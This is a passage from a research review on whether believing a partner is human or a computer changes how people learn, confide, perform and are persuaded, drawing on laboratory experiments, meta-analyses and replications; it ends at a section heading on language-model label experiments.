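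Arousal cannot explain the whole effect of belief, because the silent readers were less aroused than the students who thought they were talking to a computer, yet learned more. Okita and colleagues therefore proposed that belief works partly through attention. Their first two experiments combined gave them usable data on arousal and attention for 59 people. Those who believed they were dealing with Alyssa kept looking at her face while she answered, whereas those who believed they were dealing with a computer looked at the face less and less.

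In the combined data, each person tended to be more aroused and attentive on the questions they later answered better than their own average. This comparison is sounder than the original one across 234 answers because the result can't be explained by some people being both more excitable and better at biology. Arousal and attention each predicted learning separately. But the researchers had not controlled either of them, and a question that a student finds easy or interesting could increase arousal, attention and the score together.

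### Live and recorded teaching

The students who believed Alyssa was human also believed she was listening to them and answering live. Okita and colleagues did not separate these beliefs. They could have done so by truthfully telling another group that the answers were recordings of a person. If that group had learned no more than the "computer" group, the benefit would have come from believing the exchange was live, not simply from believing the words were a human's.

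De Felice, Vigliocco and Hamilton (2021), in *Social interaction is a catalyst for adult human learning in online contexts*, compared live and recorded teaching by a person. The teacher told participants about unusual objects over a video call, spending about two minutes on each. Participants learned about some objects in a live conversation, where they could interrupt and ask questions, and about others by watching a recording of the teacher's conversation with the previous participant. The live and recorded lessons therefore contained the same information overall. Participants took a multiple-choice quiz straight afterwards and again a week later.

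In the first experiment, 24 people remembered more from the live lessons, both when they could see the teacher's face and when they could see only her hands. In the second, with 27 people, the researchers replaced the view of the hands with a slide of the object. Live teaching was again better when the teacher's face was visible (*p* = 0.02), but it had no significant advantage overall (*p* = 0.21). The researchers write in their summary that the second experiment replicated the advantage of live teaching, but it did so only for lessons with a visible face.

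Part of the live lesson's advantage may have come from a weakness of the recordings, which showed another learner as well as the teacher. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that the extra person may have distracted viewers from the material. In the second experiment, people tended to learn more from recorded slides than from recorded faces, though not quite significantly. A recording in which the teacher spoke directly to the viewer might have come closer to the live lesson.

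These experiments do not test perceived agency, because nobody in them thought that the teacher was a computer. They also changed much more than belief. In a live lesson the teacher responded to the learner, whereas the viewer of a recording could only watch her respond to someone else. A student of "Alyssa" received no such response, because the recorded answers would have been the same whatever the student did. A computer tutor that answers a learner's own questions can respond in this way without anyone mistaking it for a person.

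De Felice and colleagues doubt that the live learners did better because they could ask for clarification, since the teacher made sure to give the information twice in every session. They suggest that taking part in a conversation helps the learner and teacher attend to the same thing and build on what they both know. This is close to Okita and colleagues' idea that people learn more when they act socially than when they only listen. But the live learners had a teacher who could adjust to them, while Okita's students only believed that someone was there.

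## Laboratory evidence on persuasion, performance and self-disclosure

Researchers can separate the effect of a partner's responsiveness from the effect of believing the partner is human by varying both in the same experiment. Von der Pütten and colleagues did this in 2010 with a virtual character that listened while people talked about themselves. They wanted to test the media equation, its revised version and the threshold model against one another.

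### A character that nods

The researchers sat 83 adults from Los Angeles, one at a time, in front of a screen showing a female character. They told some participants that the character was a program that could see and hear them. They told the others that another participant in a different room would ask them three questions, and that the character would copy this person's head movements. Both groups faced the same software, while an experimenter triggered the recorded questions.

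The researchers also varied how the character listened. For about half of the participants in each belief group, it nodded quickly in response to their voice and movements as they talked, and the experimenter made it nod more slowly at the end of each answer. For the rest, it blinked, breathed and shifted its posture, but stared at them without reacting to anything they said.

The character asked participants about their most special experience of the previous day, the characteristics they were most proud of and the biggest disappointment of their life. The researchers ignored the first answer, because people who came on a Monday had a whole Sunday to talk about. They counted the characteristics in the second answer and judged how intimate the third was. They classed a young sister's diabetes as an intimate disappointment, but not a wish to be wealthy. They also counted words and hesitations,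 and gave participants questionnaires about their mood, the character, their rapport with it and social presence. This produced 20 numerical outcomes, in addition to the intimacy rating.

Belief affected only one of the 20 outcomes. People who thought they had talked to a program felt more afraid and ashamed afterwards (*d* of about 0.5). Nodding affected three outcomes. People spoke almost twice as much to the nodding character (226 words on average, against 119) and felt more strongly that they and the character were aware of each other. They also thought it weaker and more naive, perhaps because it nodded at everything. Neither belief nor nodding detectably affected how much people revealed about themselves.

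With 20 outcomes and a 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant result even if belief had no effect. The three significant results for nodding are somewhat better evidence, because chance would produce three or more about 8 per cent of the time if the outcomes were independent. None of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, which requires a *p* value below 0.0025. The lowest was 0.008, for the number of words. That result is still easy to believe, because speakers usually take a listener's nods as encouragement to continue.

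The experiment could also have been too small to detect an effect of belief that matters in practice. With about 40 people under each belief, it had 80 per cent power only for a *d* of about 0.6 or more, and would have missed a true effect of 0.3 nearly three times out of four. Although their paper is titled *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten and colleagues acknowledged that a lack of significant differences cannot verify the media equation. They reported no manipulation check, so we don't know how many people believed that a silent, staring character represented another participant.

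The results fit the revised media equation best, since behaviour seemed to matter and belief did not. They are harder to reconcile with the threshold model, which predicts a weaker social response when people thought the staring character was a program than in the other three conditions. If even the nodding character was too crude to pass the threshold as a program, only the supposed human would have had any influence, and belief should have made a large difference whether the character nodded or stared. The model could explain why belief seemed not to matter if the staring character was already realistic enough under both beliefs, but von der Pütten and colleagues thought this highly unlikely.

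*Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) tested a bigger difference in social cues. The researchers asked 90 people the same three questions, either through the nodding character or in a text window. Whether participants believed they were dealing with a human or a machine, an experimenter next door triggered the questions. To make the supposed human in the text window more believable, the researchers added a send button, a delay of 15 to 30 seconds and a message that the other participant was typing.

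Belief again affected one outcome, social presence, which people who thought they were dealing with a human rated 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for those who thought it was a computer. The difference is too large to dismiss as one chance result among 20, but the scale's questions are about whether "the person" seems conscious and alive, so participants may have repeated what the researchers had told them. The character drew more attention than the text window and made a less negative impression, but neither belief nor the interface detectably affected how much people said or revealed.

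### Persuasion and the missing interaction

In *Virtual humans and persuasion*, Guadagno, Blascovich and colleagues (2007) varied whether participants believed a human controlled a virtual character and how realistically the character behaved, to see how this affected attitude change. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, participants felt more social presence when they believed a human was in control and when the character behaved more realistically. The two factors did not interact, so the effect of belief did not detectably depend on how realistically the character behaved.

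The threshold model predicts that belief and realism interact, because believing a character is human should matter only when the character is too crude to pass the threshold without that belief. The invented scores below show how much influence a character might have if either the model is right or belief and realism have separate effects.

| | Crude "human" | Realistic "human" | Crude "computer" | Realistic "computer" |
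|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold model** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Separate effects** | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Under the threshold model, believing that a character is human adds 10 points to the crude character's influence and nothing to the realistic one's. If belief and realism have separate effects, the belief adds 3 points to both. Guadagno and colleagues' results for social presence resemble the separate-effects pattern, and von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that those results do not support the threshold model.

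This conclusion may be too strong for social presence. The model's threshold lies between social presence and influence, so belief and realism could add to social presence separately, as Guadagno and colleagues found, and still interact in their effect on persuasion. Finding no interaction in attitude change is therefore stronger evidence against the model than finding none in social presence.

Interactions are also hard to detect. The 2010 experiment had only about 21 people in each combination of belief and nodding. It would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of belief were about 1.2 standard deviations larger for the staring character than for the nodding one. Few effects in psychology are that large, so the failure to find an interaction is only weak evidence against a moderate one.

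The evidence that a character's behaviour affects persuasion is clearer. Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a computer-controlled character present an argument while either copying the listener's head movements after a four-second delay or replaying another participant's. The character that copied the listener was more persuasive, even though participants could not explicitly detect the mimicry. They did not vary whether participants believed the character was human, so the result does not show whether that belief would have made the mimicry more effective.

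Even Nass, who helped to develop the media equation, found some effects of belief. Morkes, Kernal and Nass (2000), in *Effects of humor in task-oriented human-computer interaction*, had people work on a task with a text-based partner who either joked or did not. According to Appel and colleagues, people responded socially to a supposed computer, but more strongly to a supposed human. Morkes and colleagues took this as evidence that social responses vary by degree, and that interacting with a computer is not fully equivalent to interacting with a person.

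### Performing in front of an audience

People can influence each other without trying to persuade. An audience tends to improve people's performance on tasks they have practised (*social facilitation*) and worsen it on tasks they have not (*social inhibition*). *Social inhibition in immersive virtual environments* (Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth, 2003) tested whether a virtual audience has the same effects.

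Participants performed a practised or an unpractised task, alone or in front of two virtual characters. Some believed that people controlled the characters, while others believed that a computer did. As Appel and colleagues describe the results, believing that people controlled the characters impaired performance on the unpractised task, whereas participants who believed that a computer controlled them performed about as well as those working alone. On the practised task, believing that people controlled the characters did not detectably improve performance.

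The impairment is hard to explain with the strict media equation, because the characters provided the same social cues whether or not participants believed people controlled them. It fits the threshold model, but a simpler explanation is that people struggling with a task may worry about what an observer thinks of them, and have no reason to worry if the observer is a program. Practised performers have less to be embarrassed about, and may already have been close to their best, leaving little room for an audience to help.

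Some reactions may depend on both belief and behaviour. Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) varied whether participants believed a person or a computer controlled a character in virtual reality, and whether the character looked at them. People kept further from the character's front than from its back, as they might with a stranger. When they believed a computer controlled it, they gave it more room if it met their gaze. When the character walked into their personal space, they moved furthest away if they believed a computer controlled it. Von der Pütten and colleagues add that the pattern the threshold model predicts appeared among women, so it depended at least partly on gender.

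People may step aside for a program-controlled character only because they expect it to walk through them. A researcher could remove this reason by showing participants beforehand that the character always stops in time. Any remaining difference in distance would be better evidence of a social response.

Believing that a partner is human does not always affect the feeling of being with someone. In *The effect of the agency and anthropomorphism*, Nowak and Biocca (2003) told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was a computer. They represented the partner with a realistic face, an abstract pair of eyes and a mouth, or no picture. The picture affected social presence, but what participants were told had no detectable effect on social presence or copresence. Nowak and Biocca cautioned that they could draw no firm conclusion from the nonsignificant differences.

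Questionnaires may also miss effects that show in people's behaviour. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, had participants talk to an ordinary computer that played recorded speech. Those who thought the interviewer was human smiled more and filled more silences with sounds such as "um" than those who thought it was an artificial intelligence. Yet the two groups rated the interviewer no differently and reported similar moods. People may smile out of habit, to please someone who can see them, without feeling any warmer towards the interviewer.

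### Confiding in an automated interviewer

People may tell a machine more if they worry less about its opinion of them, a possibility researchers had noticed long before virtual characters existed. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis in which people disclosed more on computerised questionnaires than on traditional ones, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. They also describe a survey method in which people seal their written answers in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read their answers later. The thought of someone judging them as they speak seems to be what inhibits them.

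Gratch and colleagues tested this idea with an animated interviewer that screened people for mental health problems. It began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with happier topics. It nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. The researchers separately varied whether software or a hidden operator controlled the interviewer and what they told participants about who was in control.

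People who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear that it would judge them than people who believed a human operator controlled it, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also showed less *impression management*, the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. Whether an operator was actually in control had no detectable effect on either measure. It affected only usability ratings, which were higher with an operator, probably because the software made more mistakes.

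Gratch and colleagues give a *d* of 0.75 for the difference in fear, but their own test statistic implies a smaller effect. With two groups of similar size:

*d* ≈ 2 × √(*F* / degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39

The difference in impression management was about as large and only just significant. Both analyses excluded people who did not believe what the researchers told them, so the estimates may partly reflect who remained in each group.

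Believing that the interviewer was human may not have caused the difference. The researchers told people in the "human" group that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Patients might feel the same about an automated interviewer if a nurse were watching on a monitor, and they might speak freely to a human who could not see them and did not know their name.

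Participants who feel less afraid do not necessarily reveal more, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they had only self-reports. The same team published what is evidently the same experiment in a journal article, also called *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014). In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of research, writing that people who believed they were dealing with a computer also displayed their emotions more intensely and that raters judged them more willing to disclose. Emotional displays and raters' judgements are better measures of openness than a questionnaire about fear.

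The results still conflict with those of von der Pütten and colleagues, whose participants felt more afraid and ashamed after talking to a supposed program and revealed no more to it. Gratch worked on both experiments. Chance may explain the disagreement, since the earlier result was one of 20 results. Also, the supposed human in the earlier experiment was a fellow participant asking about pride and disappointment, while in the later one it was a member of the research team asking about psychological symptoms. People probably have more reason to fear the judgement of the research team member.

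The benefit may not last, either. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients talked repeatedly to a virtual character or used a text-based system. Over time, the patients who talked to the character increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while those who used text did so less. People may open up to a friendly character at first, but later want to keep up a good impression.

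### Later tests with chatbots

Alsaad and colleagues expected people to confide more in a medical chatbot than in a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a consultation in which they had mentioned feeling disconnected from friends and family. One group saw the conversation on a phone screen as a chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and another saw the same words as a chat with "MindGuideBot". A third group imagined talking to a doctor in person. The conversation ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that other people don't.

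People were most willing to disclose private information to the doctor in person (4.78 on average), followed by the online doctor (4.23) and the chatbot (3.85). The online doctor and the chatbot differed only in label, and the gap between them was not significant (*d* = 0.22, *p* = 0.15). The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in person was significant, but that comparison changes the medium as well as the supposed source. The researchers nevertheless concluded that people are less willing to confide in chatbots than in humans. The three groups felt about equally free from judgement.

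Most people who saw the doctor's name seem to have leaned towards thinking they had chatted with a machine. When asked if they had, they averaged 5.12 out of 7, where 7 meant they strongly agreed, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people are convinced they are chatting with a human. The researchers also asked only what people would be willing to disclose, so the experiment did not measure actual disclosure.

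In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found that people put less into a conversation when they were told their partner was an AI. German students took turns with a partner in answering increasingly personal questions, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The students did not know that the partner's answers were already written, some by real students and others by PaLM 2, a Google language model writing as six fictional students. The researchers labelled each kind of answer as human for some participants and as AI for others.

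Among the 334 participants in this part of the research, those who saw the AI label wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner, though they still felt some closeness. The researchers interpret the shorter replies as lower motivation. When both were labelled human, PaLM 2 made people feel closer than the real students did, apparently because its answers revealed more about its invented characters. The label and the actual source therefore had separate effects, and comparing only correctly labelled humans and AIs could have hidden the model's advantage.

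The AI label may also have changed how people understood the answers. A partner that gives its name, age and field of study and then describes its feelings sounds open if people think it is a student, but insincere if they think it is a program. People may have held back because they thought the disclosures were fake, and might respond better to an AI that spoke truthfully about itself. The data come from 2024, and students who have since grown used to confiding in chatbots might react differently.

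Other recent research supports the idea that a machine can be easier to talk to, but does not isolate the effect of believing that the machine is human. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), an exploratory study of generative AI, links deep self-disclosure to the perception that the AI follows the user's train of thought and the perception that it will not judge because it is not human. These are correlations, and people who had confided a great deal may have decided afterwards that the AI understood them.

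*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) describes three experiments in which 114 people answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that such comparisons have found no significant difference in the topics people choose. But the partners differed in voice and body as well as in what people believed about them, and people can discuss the same topic more or less honestly.

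### Judgement and reciprocity

Concern about being judged may largely explain when believing that a machine is human matters. A human observer can think badly of someone who fails at an unfamiliar task or admits to disturbing symptoms, so people who believe a human is observing them should perform and disclose differently. People have less reason to fear judgement on tasks they have mastered, and on those tasks the belief had no detectable effect. Their impression of a character, and how long they talk to it, may depend more on whether it reacts to them than on whether they believe it is human.

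Fear of judgement cannot explain Kleinert and colleagues' results, because it should have made people write more to the supposed AI. Their participants were trying to get to know someone, and a program could not return their interest. Believing that a partner is human may therefore give people a reason to hide what embarrasses them, but also a reason to share what might bring them closer to that partner. The first reason should matter more in a medical screening, and the second in a conversation between potential friends.

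This explanation is tentative because it comes from comparing a few experiments after their results were known. Researchers could test it by telling two groups that the interviewer is human, but telling only one of them that this person cannot see or identify them. They could tell a third group that software is asking the questions while a doctor listens. If people hold back because they fear judgement, they should reveal more to the human who cannot identify them than to the software with a doctor listening.

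## What the pooled studies and replications show

Most of the laboratory experiments on virtual characters had too few participants to detect a modest effect of belief, and the experiments on self-disclosure had conflicting results. A meta-analysis can give a more precise answer by combining many small experiments, if they measure much the same thing and researchers have published their null results as well as their positive ones.

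### How a meta-analysis combines results

The researcher converts each result to a standardised difference, so that test scores and questionnaire ratings have the same unit, and then takes a weighted average. In the simplest version, a study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to push the estimate from the truth. Suppose that an experiment with 400 people finds an effect of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1, and an experiment with 36 people finds an effect of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.33. Their weights are 100 and about 9:

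(100 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.7) / 109 ≈ 0.15

This version assumes that both experiments estimate the same true effect. But believing that a character is human may matter more in one task than in another. A *random-effects* model allows for this by adding the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the weights become 10 and 5, and the average rises to 0.30. The small experiment now has a much larger share of the weight, which is a drawback if small experiments tend to overestimate effects.

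*Heterogeneity* is variation between results beyond what chance would produce. When it is high, the average may be a poor guide to any particular situation.

### Virtual characters

*Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on digital characters and found that avatars, which people control, had more social influence than agents, which computers control. This is almost certainly the meta-analysis that Nowak and Fox later summarised as finding an advantage for both actual and believed human control.

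Zhou and colleagues criticise this meta-analysis for merging different kinds of outcome. Suppose that believing a character is human raises people's ratings of it by 0.6 standard deviations but does not change their behaviour. Pooling equal numbers of ratings and behavioural measures would give an average of 0.3, which is too low for the ratings and too high for the behaviour. A school relying on that average might pay for human tutors to improve its pupils' results, when the only effect would be that pupils liked the tutors more.

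Felnhofer and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing social presence, evaluations and behaviour separately. In their 20 virtual reality studies, with 911 participants, believing that a human controlled the character increased social presence (*g* = 0.65), so the average person who believed in a human felt more social presence than about 74 per cent of those who believed in a computer. The effect on evaluations of the character was smaller (*g* = 0.30), and they found no effect on behaviour.

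They concluded that deliberate responses depend on perceived agency and automatic behaviour does not, much as the threshold model predicts. But the studies averaged only about 23 people for each belief. A single study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Pooling the studies helps, but it may still have missed a small effect on behaviour.

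The effect on social presence was also larger in neutral tasks than in negative ones, perhaps because an unpleasant task leaves people with less attention to consider who is in control.

An older meta-analysis by Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, covering 25 studies, found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Adding a face to a computer interface affected users' opinions more than their performance or memory. Overall, the face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.3. These experiments varied what was on the screen, not what people believed about it, but they are another reason not to treat a favourable rating as a sign of influence.

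Zhou and colleagues assembled a much larger pool of 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. They included only studies in which the machine and the human partner performed equally well. In the table of their main estimates below, a negative number means people showed less of the response towards a machine than towards a human.

| Response | Difference (*g*) | 95 per cent interval | Studies |
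|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
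| Bodily and emotional arousal | −0.09 | −0.34 to 0.17 | 6 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People shared less money with machines than with other people, made less effort to see things from a machine's point of view and felt less guilt towards it. But they relied on machines about as much as on people when taking a risk. Of these measures, social alignment is the closest to compliance, because it includes taking a partner's advice, along with matching its movements and keeping a suitable distance from it. The whole interval for social alignment lies within 0.1 of zero, so any average difference between machines and people is probably negligible.

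Zhou and colleagues also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. The data on social alignment were about 19 times more probable if the partner's identity had no effect. For subjective trust the ratio was less than 3, which is weak evidence of no effect, so people may still trust machines slightly less.

The near-zero average for self-disclosure is harder to interpret. Belief may make no difference, or people may hide embarrassing facts from a human in some studies and confide more in a human in others. In the second case, the results should vary more than chance would produce. Zhou and colleagues detected no such variation, but nine studies provide only a weak test.

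Their 23 types of response do not include attitude change or separate learning from other kinds of task performance. They also left out consequences that appear only after the interaction. None of the machines in the studies they pooled used generative AI, so they describe their estimates as a benchmark for the period before it.

### When only the belief differs

In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, the human and machine partners performed equally well, but their voices and appearances could differ. For example, a study could compare a robot with a person sitting in the same chair. If participants thought the robot less competent, they may have been reacting to its body as well as to the knowledge that it was a machine.

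Appearance explained much of the difference in ratings. Machines that looked different from the human partner scored 0.54 lower on likeability, while machines that looked the same scored only 0.06 lower, which was not significant. For perceived competence, the gap shrank from 0.61 when appearances differed to 0.17 when they matched. The 0.17 gap comes from eight studies and was not significant, but its interval extends to a disadvantage of 0.43, so belief could still have a moderate effect on perceived competence.

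The studies closest to label-only experiments used what Zhou and colleagues call a *pseudo-human*, a program that participants believed was a person. In three such studies, people rated the partner's rapport, empathy and similar qualities almost identically whether they believed it was a person or a program (*g* = −0.004), but the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.31.

In five other studies, participants read a description of a partner and imagined dealing with it. Machines scored 0.71 lower on the same qualities in these studies, whereas studies of real-time interaction found no significant difference. People may expect to miss human contact more than they do when a machine actually responds to them. If so, the medical chatbot experiment by Alsaad and colleagues could have exaggerated people's reluctance to confide in a chatbot, because its participants only imagined a consultation.

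Zhou and colleagues did not make the same comparisons for prosocial behaviour or moral engagement, because those results varied too little to need explaining. Their estimates therefore do not show how much of the largest behavioural difference comes from belief alone.

### Persuasion by AI and human sources

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI sources were as persuasive as human ones. They had less effect on people's intentions, but their effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour did not differ significantly.

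The result for intentions is odd, because people usually intend to do something before they do it. Some people may dislike the idea of taking advice from an AI but take it anyway when it is useful. Or the experiments that measured behaviour may have been too few or too varied to reveal a difference.

The overall average hides some differences in opposite directions. According to CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, AI was less persuasive than humans in the role of a decision maker or doctor. But AI influenced actual behaviour more than humans did when communication was one-way, an advantage that disappeared when people could reply. CityU's account suggests that merely seeing an AI source reminds people of the stereotype that machines are accurate and objective, and that interaction weakens this stereotype. If so, the machine heuristic will help a recommendation labelled as coming from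 AI more than it helps a chatbot.

Huang and Wang compared AI and human communicators overall, which can mix the effect of the label with the effect of what the source says or does. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) focused on who produced the content. It pooled 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (*g* = 0.02). This estimates the effect of who actually produced the content, so believing that the source is human could still have a large effect or none.

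The results varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report that the choice of language model, the subject and whether the exchange was interactive together explained 82 per cent of this variation. But with only 12 results, a statistical model with this many factors can fit well by chance, and none of the factors was significant by itself. The language models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the finding of equality applies to systems that developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

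Another analysis, published online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, pools 440 results from 172 studies (76,142 participants) on how people respond to something labelled as AI compared with a human equivalent. The average response to the AI was 0.21 standard deviations less favourable (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.29). But effects varied so much between studies that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.20 standard deviations in favour of the human to 0.78 in favour of the AI.

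The disadvantage has shrunk from more than 0.4 in studies from the 2010s to 0.12 in those published since 2020. It was 0.27 when the human was an expert and almost zero when the human was not. An experiment that compares an AI with a human expert may therefore measure respect for expertise as much as any preference for humans.

In the studies since 2020, people's opinions of the AI and the human were about equally favourable, but their behavioural responses to the AI were still 0.19 less favourable. This seems to reverse the pattern in virtual reality, where belief affected ratings but not behaviour. The results may differ because the behavioural responses in *Descriptive Statistics* apparently include what people said they would do. For measures of actual behaviour, across all years, the AI's disadvantage was 0.14 and not significant, which is closer to Huang and Wang's result.

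Readers also seem to find news slightly less credible when they believe a machine wrote it. Wang and Huang found this when they pooled 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*. Kim, Lee and Park found a similarly small penalty across 31 studies that compared AI and human labels, and the penalty was larger when humans had written the articles. Researchers who put both labels on AI-written text, as many now do, may therefore find a smaller effect than they would with human writing. A reader who finds an article slightly less credible can still be persuaded by it.

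### Missing results

*Publication bias* arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than nonsignificant ones. Suppose that believing a tutor is human improves learning by 0.3, and that many teams each test this with 35 students. If only the significant improvements are published, the published estimates will average about 0.85. Pooling 20 of them would produce a narrow confidence interval around an estimate nearly three times the true effect.

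Researchers often look for this bias with *Egger's test*, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects. Another method, *trim-and-fill*, estimates which results are missing and adds them to the pool. Hölbling and colleagues obtained a significant Egger's test (*p* = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies, and they judged the risk of bias to be low. Neither method is reliable with so few results. Small studies may also find larger effects for reasons other than this bias, such as closer supervision of participants. In the invented example above, Egger's test would be little help because every study is the same size.

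Zhou and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but they tested for it only on outcomes with at least ten studies, which excluded prosocial behaviour, moral engagement, social presence and self-disclosure. They also searched only for peer-reviewed articles, so they missed any unpublished studies that found no difference. Including such studies would probably shrink the difference in prosocial behaviour without removing it, since people have an obvious reason not to give money to a program.

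Zhou and colleagues' estimate for social presence is less secure because it depended on how they treated results with missing numbers. Some articles state that a difference was not significant without giving the numbers needed to calculate its size. A reviewer has to leave such results out, which favours larger effects, or guess their size. Zhou and colleagues asked for more studies before drawing a firm conclusion.

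### Repeating the early computer experiments

Bias in the published record is one reason to repeat an experiment. In a *direct repeat*, researchers follow the original procedure as closely as they can with new participants, while in a related study they test the same idea with a different task or technology. A related study can show that the idea applies more widely, but if it finds no effect, the idea may still be right about the original situation.

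*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) directly replicated the politeness experiment that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what they already knew, and then gave them a 12-question test. It told everyone they had answered eight correctly and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", using either the same computer or an identical one in the next room.

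In 1994, people who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 for those who used the other one. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar tested 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups averaged 5.7. We can estimate the original effect from its test statistic:

*d* = 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.6

Heyselaar's estimate was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.37 to 0.31. The new experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original one, but it was too small to rule out a slight tendency to be polite.

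Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly used them to write documents and emails, and a computer that taught people and praised itself was a novelty. Research on other technologies gives this explanation some support. For example, children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage faded after three weeks. People who chatted repeatedly with a chatbot over a similar period felt less and less close to it.

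If the novelty explanation is correct, it contradicts Reeves and Nass, who held that experience with computers should make no difference because the responses are automatic. But it is hard to test with earlier studies. Heyselaar counts robots as new in a 2016 study that found social responses and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not, while a text chatbot counts as familiar in 2003. Almost any mixture of results would fit if researchers decided what was new after seeing them. A better test would compare people who have used a technology for different lengths of time.

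The original experiment had 20 people in the comparison, and it may have greatly exaggerated a small effect or found one by chance. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require anything to have changed since 1994.

Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people used to connected devices assumed the second computer would share their answers with the first, and so were polite to both. The ratings fit this explanation well, since both new groups gave scores close to those of the polite group in 1994, and their answers varied about as little. But comparing the absolute scores provides only weak evidence, because Dutch students in 2022 may have judged the lesson differently from Stanford students three decades earlier.

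Nobody in either experiment believed that a human was answering, so the replication does not measure the effect of perceived agency. It does weaken one reason for thinking that perceived agency should not matter, which is the claim that people automatically treat computers as people.

Related studies have given mixed results. Heyselaar lists studies that found social responses to a voice navigation system and to Alexa, and others that did not find them with other chatbots and robots. The more recent *One size fits all?* adapted a test of considerate behaviour between people for use with robots, and its participants treated robots less considerately than people treat one another. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-like voice. It reproduced some of the original results, generally with smaller effects.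 It studied how a chatbot writes rather than who people think is writing, so it is more relevant to the revised media equation than to belief.

### Repeating the Stanford experiments

Okita and colleagues repeated their own learning experiment almost exactly, but this time the same confederate met both groups. A simple meta-analysis that treats their two results as estimates of a single effect gives an average *d* of about 1.1, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.6. Even the lower end is a medium effect, whereas Zhou and colleagues' average for task performance is almost exactly zero. Both could be right, because task performance includes measures other than learning, such as reaction times. A different team, using other lessons and far more students, could show whether the benefit extends beyond the passage about fever.

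The shooting-game experiment by Fodor and colleagues addresses much the same question as Lim and Reeves's work on game characters but does not replicate it, so its fading difference in arousal cannot confirm or refute the earlier result. De Felice and colleagues' comparison of live and recorded teaching is an even looser match for Okita and colleagues' experiment, because the learners in De Felice and colleagues' study always knew that the teacher was human.

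Nowak and Fox argue that results in this field are hard to replicate partly because definitions and manipulation checks are inconsistent. A faithful replication has to reproduce the participants' beliefs as well as the procedure. Students who met "Alyssa" in the original experiments had little experience with software that could hold a conversation. If a new team told the same story today and half of the students suspected a language model, the two groups might learn equally well because many of them believed the same thing.

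## Experiments that change only the label on a language model

A language model can hold a different conversation with every participant, so researchers no longer need an accomplice or recorded answers to make a partner seem human. They can have hundreds of people talk to the same model and change only what they tell each person about it. Two teams did this with people who believed in conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether participants thought they were debating an AI or an expert, but Ballot and colleagues found that the model was almost twice as persuasive when people thought it was human.

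### Two similar experiments that disagree

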